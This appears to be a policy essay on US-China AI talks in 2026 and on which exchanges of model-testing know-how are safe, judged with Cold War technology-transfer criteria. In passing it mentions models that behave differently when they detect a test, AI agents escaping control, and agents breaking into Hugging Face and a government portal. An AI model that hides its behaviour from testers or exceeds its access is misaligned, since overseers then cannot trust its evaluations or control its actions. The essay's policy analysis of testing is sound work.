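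The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Chinese officials kept calling it AI in their own statements. The difference matters because superintelligence ordinarily means a system far more capable than any human, which would exclude many of the programs that could cause an incident today. The Trump administration seems to use the term for AI in general.

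Berkowitz noted that the agreement left unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each government would have to tell the other. Nearly eight weeks later, on 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not reveal who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

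Some observers had compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. If an AI system built by one country's companies began attacking computers in the other, officials could use such a channel to explain that nobody had ordered the attack. They would not need to reveal how the system worked, though they might have to admit that they had lost control of it. As the summit ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argued in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, that the two countries should get used to talking before a crisis.

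According to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026), Bessent said later talks could widen to cover how to respond to AI agents that nobody can control and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. Both countries face these dangers, so neither has an obvious reason to want the other to handle them badly.

On 28 September Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry, called the dialogue an "important pathway for global AI for good and for all" and said Beijing was ready to continue it. He also wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. Trump, by contrast, said at the November summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to the American broadcaster VOA. Talks between the two governments alone may therefore be about as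 much as both can accept.

### Bessent's speech on testing

On 10 November Bessent spoke at a dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times published a Reuters report based on his prepared remarks, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the new dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also said the United States expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to discuss how to keep human judgement "firmly in command of this technology".

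Such an exchange would be an AI evaluation contact, meaning any exchange between two countries' AI testers about how to test models or what the tests found. It goes further than the incident channel because a useful discussion of testing requires specialists who can explain their methods, while an official can warn of an attack in two sentences.

Bessent said only that he expected such an exchange. He did not announce an agreement, name the testers or explain what would count as a best practice. The phrase could cover published advice about designing a fair test or unpublished methods for finding out whether a model can help someone build a weapon. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, has the same sentence as Reuters, so the wording is probably reliable.

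The Chinese press also reported this part of the speech. 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reported that Bessent hoped to set up a channel for reporting risks and to exchange norms for testing large models. The Chinese word for "norms" (*guifan*) can also mean technical standards, so it sounds a little firmer than "best practices". China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner and called for more cooperation in trade, science and technology, and culture. In the outlet's summary of his speech, he did not take up the offer on testing.

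### The testers

Bessent told a House committee in September that he "manages the relationship with China on AI", as Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* reported. The Treasury had been asking banks about AI risks since March. It also ran Project Gold Eagle, which Bessent described as a clearinghouse for what the government learned about resilience and a forum for federal agencies to share information on cybersecurity. Some of those agencies had been examining AI models for more than five months. But the Treasury's main business is finance, so detailed talks on testing would need people from outside the Treasury.

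The most likely American participant is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. He told it to lead unclassified tests of AI systems that might threaten national security, such as those that could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. He also told it to assess foreign rivals' systems and look for hidden malicious behaviour in them, and expected it to work with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, among others. That September, CAISI published tests of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and judged them less capable and less secure than the American models it tested.

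Several Chinese bodies might take part. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, requires companies to assess the security of many public AI services and register them. It is closely tied to the Communist Party's commission on cyberspace. It issued its 2023 rules on generative AI jointly with six other bodies, including the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. In February 2025, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Its members include Tsinghua University, which also does defence research, as well as the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry.

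American officials would therefore have trouble finding a purely civilian partner in China, and Chinese officials could say much the same about CAISI. Each side should expect what its testers say to reach the other side's security agencies, even though working at Tsinghua or CAISI does not make a computer scientist or engineer an intelligence officer. Both governments would probably want reports of what the other side's testers said, since the Americans debriefed their own scientists during the Cold War as well as watching the Soviet ones.

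### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during an Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The talks were friendly, but The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described new friction over technology. Three days earlier, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers could rent in overseas data centres. Nvidia's chief executive had also just resigned over a relationship with a woman whom American security services reportedly suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless, and Nvidia had said its board had no reason to believe any secrets were compromised.

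Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, covers AI in one sentence. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The account does not mention military uses, model testing or the incident channel.

Bessent gave a more specific account the next day, telling the television network CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also said that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* includes a third version from the same interview, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

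These versions differ in scope. The first would cover every military decision, including whether a drone fires at a single vehicle. The third would cover only the launch of a major operation, so a commander could approve an attack and leave the choice of targets to software. The Czech report raised the question of whether approving a whole operation would be enough, or whether a commander would have to confirm each strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

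VOA also reported that none of the written statements released after the talks included the understanding, so the only detailed evidence for it is what one American official, Bessent, said on television. He may well have described the conversation correctly, since Xi's words about human control are consistent with his account. But no published Chinese account of the meeting mentions any limit on military AI. Biden had obtained less from Xi in 2024, but both governments had put it in writing.

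American policy has not yet settled what human involvement means either. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, noted that Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September to expand the military's use of AI and drones. Frudd added that Senator Mark Kelly had introduced two bills in June to preserve human accountability and judgement in the use of such weapons, and that Congress had passed neither. *The Epoch Times*, which published the article, is very hostile to the Chinese government, but these points concern public acts in Washington.

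Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", and he told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He did not list any. In September he had been reluctant to add any guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

The next AI dialogue was due on 27 November. According to 聯合新聞網, the two sides had been working online and in person, under the trade mechanism, to settle its agenda and participants. Trump and Xi also expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Tying AI to the trade talks gives it the attention of very senior people but also exposes it to tariff disputes. The two countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

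### Support and objections

The former American officials whom Chow quoted in July supported the talks because they would serve American security. They said that meeting Chinese officials would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. The CIA's exchange staff had valued Soviet visits for the same reason in the 1950s. The argument should appeal to people who distrust China, but Chinese officials can learn about American weaknesses at the same meetings.

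Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace gave a different reason at a Brookings Institution discussion on 6 October. According to China Daily, he argued that technical exchanges could make both countries' practices safer without either having to accept binding limits. One subject he suggested was how to test models that may behave differently once they recognise a test, since developers may release a dangerous model if it behaves well only while being watched. Another was how to contain advanced models in sandboxes, the closed computing environments where developers run a model so that it cannot reach outside systems. He thought the best near-term result might be "short of cooperation" but better than unrestrained competition.

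Kyle Chan of Brookings wanted the governments to begin with "selective sharing" about worrying incidents, using public information at first, and to expand it gradually instead of negotiating a full list of what each must disclose. He also thought the talks had to be official, because Chinese participants need a "green light from the top". Soviet scientists had needed similar approval, and in both cases an outsider would struggle to tell whether a visitor was speaking for himself.

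Others objected less to the talks than to turning them into arms control negotiations. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China and works at the Center for European Policy Analysis, was asked at Brookings whether arms control was a suitable model. "The short answer is no," he replied. He said the two countries see the risks differently and nobody has the data that such negotiations would need. He thought they might make more progress on standards, principles and guidelines. Like Sheehan, he did not want to start with a treaty.

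Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA he agreed that military AI needed clear limits. He feared that without them, commanders under pressure would come to rely on a machine's recommendations. But he said there were still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start, worsen or prolong a war. The Shenzhen understanding would mean more if officials had worked through such cases, because they would then know which decisions a person had to make.

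Bessent, who was running the American side of the talks, made some of the harshest statements about China. He told Congress in September that Chinese developers "distill" American models, which he called "a polite scientific word for steal". Distillation means training one model on another's answers. After Shenzhen he told CNBC that Chinese models were "dangerous" and responsible for any AI-based attack one saw, and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. In the published excerpts, he gave no evidence for the sweeping claim about attacks.

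Bessent saw no contradiction between competing with China and talking to it. He thought China was "probably many years behind" on chips, and he wanted to keep it there. He also thought the two countries had a common interest in preventing an AI system from starting a military operation. His position is coherent as long as officials can separate what makes AI safer from what makes it more capable. This is hard for some kinds of testing, because a tester who discovers what a model can do learns something about both.

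How much the United States has to lose also depends on how far ahead it is, and public estimates disagree. Trump said it was leading "by a lot". China Daily reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals on benchmark scores by about 15 percent early in the year, 9 percent in May and 3 percent in early October. China Daily is a state newspaper and has a reason to favor that figure, but the estimate came from an American firm. A gap in test scores also doesn't show how much time separates the two countries. Chinese developers might close the last 3 percent in a month, or they might match every published benchmark and still lack the chips to run their models on the American scale.

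## Applying the Cold War tests to AI evaluation contacts

Bessent's "best practices" for testing AI models could cover anything from discussing published papers to having a Chinese engineer work beside American testers for a year. An official deciding which contacts to allow could use two Cold War tests, the Bucy task force's ranking of transfer mechanisms and the Corson panel's four criteria for restricting research. Neither group considered AI evaluation, so applying their tests to it produces inferences rather than findings of either report.

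### How far behind China is

Both tests depend on lead time. In autumn 2026, estimates of China's lag in AI ranged from almost nothing to nine months, largely because people were measuring different things.

Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 3 percent compared scores on LiveBench, a set of benchmark tests. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* gives the scores. By late November the best Chinese model was much further behind on an index that the firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Other estimates give the gap in months. The research group Epoch AI compared one Chinese model with one American model. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, compared the strongest models of any kind with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the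 numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves.

| Measure | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| LiveBench scores, early October | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (81.1) with an Anthropic model (83.4) | 2.3 ÷ 83.4 ≈ 3% |
| Artificial Analysis index, late November | Kimi K3.1 Pro (47) with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (65) | 18 ÷ 65 ≈ 28% |
| Epoch AI's estimate | GLM 5.3 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
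| Mozilla's estimate, September | Open-weight models with the strongest models | 3 to 6 months |
| Tom's Hardware's projection, late November | Chinese models with Western ones | Up to 9 months |

The two score gaps come from different tests and models, so the 25-percentage-point difference between them does not necessarily mean that China fell that much further behind in two months. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its index, which slightly lowered Chinese models' standing. Chinese developers may also have slowed down. Tom's Hardware cited reports that tighter American rules on renting chips had delayed new GLM models, and that American companies had made it harder to distill their models. Rankings were already volatile. Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap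 with US* (2026). Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the newspaper that the gap was "narrow and fragile".

Many Chinese models are open-weight, but Chinese companies keep some models closed and Western companies release some open ones, so the lag of open-weight models and the lag of Chinese models are separate measures. Tom's Hardware confused the two when it used Mozilla's figure for open-weight models, three to six months, as China's lag and suggested that it might grow to nine months. Epoch AI's estimate is the only one in the table that gives a specific Chinese model's lag in months, although it covers just one pair of models. Half a year is therefore a reasonable but quite uncertain working figure for Chinese models.

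None of these measures shows how far Chinese testers are behind American testers, because a company's skill at building models can differ from its skill at testing them. An official judging an AI evaluation contact needs to know about the testers, but published figures cover only the models.

### What rivals can safely discuss

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) identifies four ways that joint work on AI safety could go wrong. The work could advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere or help a rival catch up. It could also expose other national secrets, such as details of digital infrastructure that a cyberattack might target, or let a hostile participant plant a hidden flaw in shared software.

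The paper rated verification and protocols as easier subjects for rivals than shared infrastructure or evaluations. Verification means checking an existing claim, such as how much computing power a company says it used to train a model. Protocols are agreed procedures, such as a common way of reporting AI incidents, and mostly set down what both sides already know. The paper did not advise rivals to avoid the harder subjects altogether.

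Evaluations are harder partly because of elicitation methods, which draw out a model's strongest performance. Testers need these methods to find out what a malicious user could do with a model, but developers may be able to build the same techniques into products, as they have already done with at least one simple technique. A numerical test of a dangerous ability can also help someone who is trying to build that ability measure their progress.

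Bessent's phrase covers both protocols and evaluation methods. Officials who write down testing principles that both countries already follow are agreeing on protocols, while specialists who explain how they get a reliable result from a difficult test are sharing evaluation methods. Beginning with standards, principles and guidelines, as James Andrew Lewis advises, would keep the talks on protocols, the easier of the two.

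Bucknall and colleagues relied on reasoning rather than records of past losses, and they had nothing like the Soviet collection lists to check their conclusions against. They also hoped that their paper would encourage cooperation. But their view that agreeing on a rule reveals less than teaching a skill fits the Bucy task force's view of industry.

### Five kinds of contact

The Defense Science Board task force did not rank scientific exchanges between governments, but it thought readers could easily place other mechanisms on its scale. The table places five kinds of AI evaluation contact on that scale and then applies the Corson panel's four criteria to them, with China in place of the Soviet Union. A contact is grey only if it meets all four.

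| Contact | How much active teaching? | Speed | Use | Advantage | Source | Inferred result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of incidents | Very little: an official describes an event, not a method | Met | Not met if the notice says only what happened and whether it is over | Small | Met: often only one government knows | Open |
| Comparison of published test methods | Little from the papers, more from questions and answers | Met | Depends on what the methods test | Small: Chinese testers can already read the papers | Not met: the methods are public | Open |
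| Sharing of test results | Little from a score, more from a full record of how testers got it | Met | Met for results on cyberattacks or weapons, not for results on bias | Small for a public model, possibly significant for an unreleased one | Not met for a public model, because others can test it; met for an unreleased one | Open for public models; grey or classified for an unreleased model's dangerous abilities |
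| Joint testing of an open-weight model | A lot: testers solve problems together | Met | Met if they test for help with cyberattacks or weapons | Significant if the Americans bring a better, unpublished method | Not met for the model; met for an unpublished method | Open with published methods; grey with unpublished ones on dangerous subjects |
| Long staff placements | The most: months of daily work with the hosts | Met | Met if the guest sees work on dangerous abilities | Probably significant | Met for the unpublished part of what the guest learns | Grey, unless the host can confine the guest to harmless work |

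AI develops so quickly that all five contacts meet the speed criterion, and an official has to use the other three criteria to distinguish between them. What the testers are studying matters as much as how long they spend together. A Chinese linguist who spends a year in an American laboratory comparing how models handle dialects may take home less of military value than a colleague who spends one afternoon on unpublished cyberattack tests.

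Incident notices can be useful without transferring much know-how. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo thought a likely trigger for a notice was an AI agent getting into websites in either country without permission. In July, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models had already broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. A government receiving a warning would want to know how to recognise the agents, which systems they had reached and whether they were still active.

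A notice could still reveal sensitive information. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguished deliberate attacks that use AI from accidents during AI research. A government reporting a research accident might have to disclose what one of its laboratories was working on. Triolo thought the channel's survival would depend on how well the governments protected such information. He also thought each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents to officials.

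### A comparison that comes out open

Suppose four testers from CAISI, the American government's testing centre, meet four from the Shanghai AI Laboratory for two days. Matt Sheehan suggested their topic, which is how to test a model that may behave differently once it detects a test. Each team brings only papers and software that it has already published.

The papers alone would be a passive mechanism, close to commercial literature near the bottom of the Bucy ranking. The conversation adds some active teaching, because a tester can ask why a method failed for him and get an answer. But two days is much shorter than the repeated exchanges over several years the task force had in mind.

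The comparison meets the speed criterion, but whether it meets the use criterion is doubtful. Testing whether a model hides its behaviour has no direct military application, although a developer could use the same test to improve a model before releasing it. The advantage to China is probably small, since its testers could have run the published software without meeting anyone. The contact clearly fails the source criterion, because anybody can obtain the methods. Failing that criterion is enough to make the contact open, so the official does not need to decide whether it meets the use criterion.

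The result would change if an American tester explained why a published method had stopped working on an unreleased model. The tester would be sharing something that only a few Americans knew, and might reveal a weakness in the model. The CAISI team should therefore agree before the meeting which models its members may discuss, which is a much easier rule to follow than a ban on anything "sensitive".

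Sheehan's other suggested subject, the sandboxes that confine models during tests, is similar. To Bucknall and colleagues, evaluating the systems that monitor and control AI did not seem to carry the same risks as evaluating the models themselves. The two teams could compare general designs, but describing unfixed security flaws in an American company's sandbox would help an attacker.

### A joint test that comes out grey

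Now suppose the same two teams spend six weeks together testing an open-weight model for its ability to help with cyberattacks. The choice of model seems safe, because each team can download it and neither has to reveal one of its own. But the Americans also bring an unpublished elicitation method that gets much more out of the model than any published method does.

This contact involves a lot of active teaching. The teams would try the method, see where it failed, adjust it and try again, which is almost exactly how the Bucy task force described an effective transfer. The Chinese testers would go home knowing how to use the method, including the parts nobody had written down.

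The contact meets the speed criterion because a developer could use a new elicitation method very soon after learning it. It meets the use criterion because cyberattack is a direct military application and the method might also improve a finished product. It meets the advantage criterion if the method works on China's strongest models and Chinese developers would not soon have found it themselves. It meets the source criterion if nobody outside the United States has the method, or if every friendly country that has it guards it equally well. Britain is the obvious country to check, because its AI institute has tested unreleased models jointly with the American one.

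If all these conditions hold, the joint test falls in a grey area. If the test materials include working attacks on real systems, the government should consider classifying them instead.

The Corson panel would have let the government bar foreign citizens from a grey project, but a test can't be joint if Chinese testers are barred. The official could instead change the project, as COMEX often did with Soviet visits. The teams could use only published methods, so that the contact would no longer meet the source criterion and would become open. They could test the model for false or biased content instead of for cyberattack. Or they could each test the model at home with their own methods and then exchange scores.

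Exchanging scores would still reveal something about the teams' methods. Suppose the Americans got the model to complete 60 percent of the tasks and the Chinese got it to complete 40 percent. The Chinese team would learn that a better method existed, which the Corson panel thought was often the most important fact about a technology. It would not learn how the method worked, but it would know that a better one was worth looking for. The teams could reveal less by reporting only whether the model passed an agreed threshold.

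A grey result is advice to the official, not a legal category. Reagan's 1985 directive on open research did not adopt the panel's grey area, so the government cannot use a grey result to restrict unclassified fundamental research it funds at universities. The government has more freedom with CAISI's staff, who are its own employees.

### What carries over from the Cold War

AI testers probably pass on know-how much as laser builders did, by working together. A paper on an AI test gives the questions and the scores, but it may leave out which failed runs the testers ignored and how long they tried before concluding that a model could not do something. The Glasgow physicists needed this kind of judgement to measure sapphire and could not get it from papers. The comparison is weaker for software, because an AI tester can run an exact copy of another team's published test, while a laser builder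 had to reconstruct a machine from a diagram. Britain's AI institute and a Singaporean foundation have both released software for running such tests.

The weaker side is also likely to learn more, as the Corson panel expected of any open exchange between unequal partners. It is less obvious which side is weaker here, because American developers have stronger models but Chinese testers presumably know more about how models behave in Chinese. Bucknall and colleagues noted that testing models in many languages requires specialists from many cultures.

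The most useful lesson from the Cold War may be that officials can change a visit instead of approving or refusing it, as they did with M. M. Golansky's tour of computer centres. AI contacts are even easier to adjust, because officials can replace one model or test with another but cannot convert a semiconductor laboratory to another use for a visit.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A small leak matters more when the lead is shorter. In 1985 the Pentagon put the US lead in microelectronics at roughly five years, so a visit that saved Soviet engineers a month would have used up less than 2 percent of it (1 ÷ 60). A month saved by Chinese developers uses up about 15 percent of a lead of six and a half months (1 ÷ 6.5). But secrets also lose their value sooner, because a rival half a year behind may soon find the same method. The task force called lead time "extremely perishable", and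 a lead of a few months is more perishable than any it studied.

Officials could discuss a method six months after American testers began using it, when much of its value to a rival would be gone. A six-month delay would have made little difference in the Soviet case.

Model weights also differ from what Soviet visitors could take home, because a copied model works as soon as someone has enough chips to run it. Copying a chip did not teach Soviet engineers how to run a factory. Someone who copied a model's weights would skip most of the absorption that the Corson panel thought would slow the Soviets down. This makes joint testing of an unreleased model dangerous, since Bucknall and colleagues warn that it may give the other side privileged access to the model and the systems around it. Testing an open-weight model removes the danger to the model but not to the testing systems.

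Distillation challenges the Bucy ranking. The task force wanted to lift controls on most product sales because buyers can rarely learn from a product how to make it, but an AI model's answers can help train another model. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from American models through distillation, The Korea Times reported. Several leading Chinese laboratories dispute that their progress came from distillation, according to Tom's Hardware. If the agencies are right, Chinese developers have gained a good deal from a passive mechanism that doesn't require visits or teaching.

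AI testers may also know more secrets than the professors who hosted Soviet visitors. A Stanford engineer mostly knew about his own laboratory's work, while a government tester may have seen unreleased models from several competing companies, including their unfixed flaws. A guest in the testers' office could learn about all these companies at once, and the companies might stop showing their models to a centre that hosted such guests. The United States could then lose some of its ability to test AI, a risk that neither Cold War report needed to address.

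Finally, the United States and China share an interest in preventing accidents. American officials usually treated better Soviet technology as a loss, but a Chinese developer who keeps an AI agent from escaping protects American computers too. Sharing this kind of technology has a Cold War precedent. Bucknall and colleagues report that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. AI safety methods fit this precedent only when testers can explain them without also showing how to make a model more capable.

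### Refusing contact or allowing it

The strongest case for refusing these contacts starts with America's short lead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, noted that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. That gives Chinese officials a reason to treat talks on testing as a way to catch up. American testers know unpublished methods and other companies' secrets. Their Chinese guests will report to their government, and American agencies say Chinese companies already extract what they can from American models. The Corson panel could rely on Soviet industry to be slow, but DeepSeek can't be expected to be. If officials wait for proof of harm, the lead will probably be gone by the time they get it. The United States can also spread safer practices without inviting anybody, by publishing them in papers that Chinese testers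 can read.

The first argument for contact is that a badly tested Chinese model could do damage outside China, for example if an agent escaped control or a terrorist group used the model to build a weapon. Americans cannot protect themselves from this by testing only American models. Publishing tests helps, but a Chinese tester who cannot get a published test to work may give up on it or trust a wrong result. McGuire himself thought dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. The extra leakage may also be small, because American and Chinese scientists already work together more than researchers from any other two countries, including on AI safety.

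These positions conflict less than they seem to. Someone who wants to keep Chinese engineers out of CAISI's offices can still favour incident notices, and someone can support talks without wanting to share unpublished elicitation methods. The real disagreement is over joint tests and longer meetings, and who is right depends on several facts that nobody has established publicly.

One question is whether the methods testers keep to themselves mainly make models safer or more capable. American officials could investigate this at home by asking developers to measure how much a given elicitation method improves their products. If the method adds almost nothing, the case for keeping it secret is weak.

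Another question is how far behind Chinese testers are. If American and Chinese teams tested the same open-weight model with their published methods, the results would give some indication, although either team could hide its best work. The case for controls also depends on how long Chinese testers would take to discover a method without help. The United States has little to protect if they would need only two months, but a two-year delay would justify much stricter controls.

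The case for contact also assumes that Chinese bodies would act on what they learned. A joint test would be worth some loss of lead time if it led a developer to fix a dangerous model before releasing it, but not if it produced a report and no change.

### Rules for an exchange

Before anybody travels, officials should specify the model, test and methods that participants may discuss at each contact. Otherwise they invite last-minute requests like that of the Soviet specialists who had visas to visit a watch company and asked to see chip firms. Any late request to add a model or method should wait for the next meeting. The scope should also exclude the weights of unreleased models and unpublished methods for eliciting cyberattack and weapons capabilities.

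Reciprocity should mean equal access to knowledge, not equal numbers of people. The Cold War academic exchange involved roughly equal numbers of people from each side, but their access was very unequal, partly because the Americans had agreed to deal with a ministry that did not control the best Soviet institutes. Before any exchange with China, American officials should find out which Chinese bodies actually test the strongest models and whether their staff may discuss the results. If CAISI explains how it tested one model, its partner should explain how it tested another. Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that a Chinese spokesman described the dialogue as based on respect, fairness and reciprocity, so the Americans could reasonably hold Beijing to equal access.

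Officials who review contacts with China need technical knowledge and a short deadline. People who run AI tests should advise them, much as the Corson panel wanted academics to advise COMEX. Before rejecting a proposal, reviewers should say what change would make it acceptable.

The panel's 60-day review of manuscripts would be too slow, since it would take up nearly a third of a lag of six and a half months. The Bucy task force's target of answering 90 percent of export requests within ten days is a better model. Incident notices should not need case-by-case review, because a warning about an attack in progress may be useless by the next morning. The two governments could instead agree on a standard form that leaves out everything about how the model works.

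Officials also need to record what they expected from each contact and what happened. There is no public evidence that anyone did this systematically for COMEX's forecasts. The record should include what reviewers thought the Chinese side would learn, what the Americans learned, any restrictions, and any work the review delayed or stopped. The National Academies panel also wanted the government to count restrictions.

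Such a record would allow a comparison that nobody made during the Cold War. Suppose American testers discussed ten methods with their Chinese counterparts and kept ten similar ones to themselves. If six of the discussed methods and five of the others appeared in Chinese papers or products within six months, the discussions probably made little difference. If nine of the discussed methods and one of the others appeared, the discussions probably taught the Chinese testers a great deal. The comparison would be rough, because officials would tend to choose the least valuable methods for discussion and some uses would never become public. Officials could improve it by listing methods they were equally willing to share, then choosing at random which ones to discuss first.
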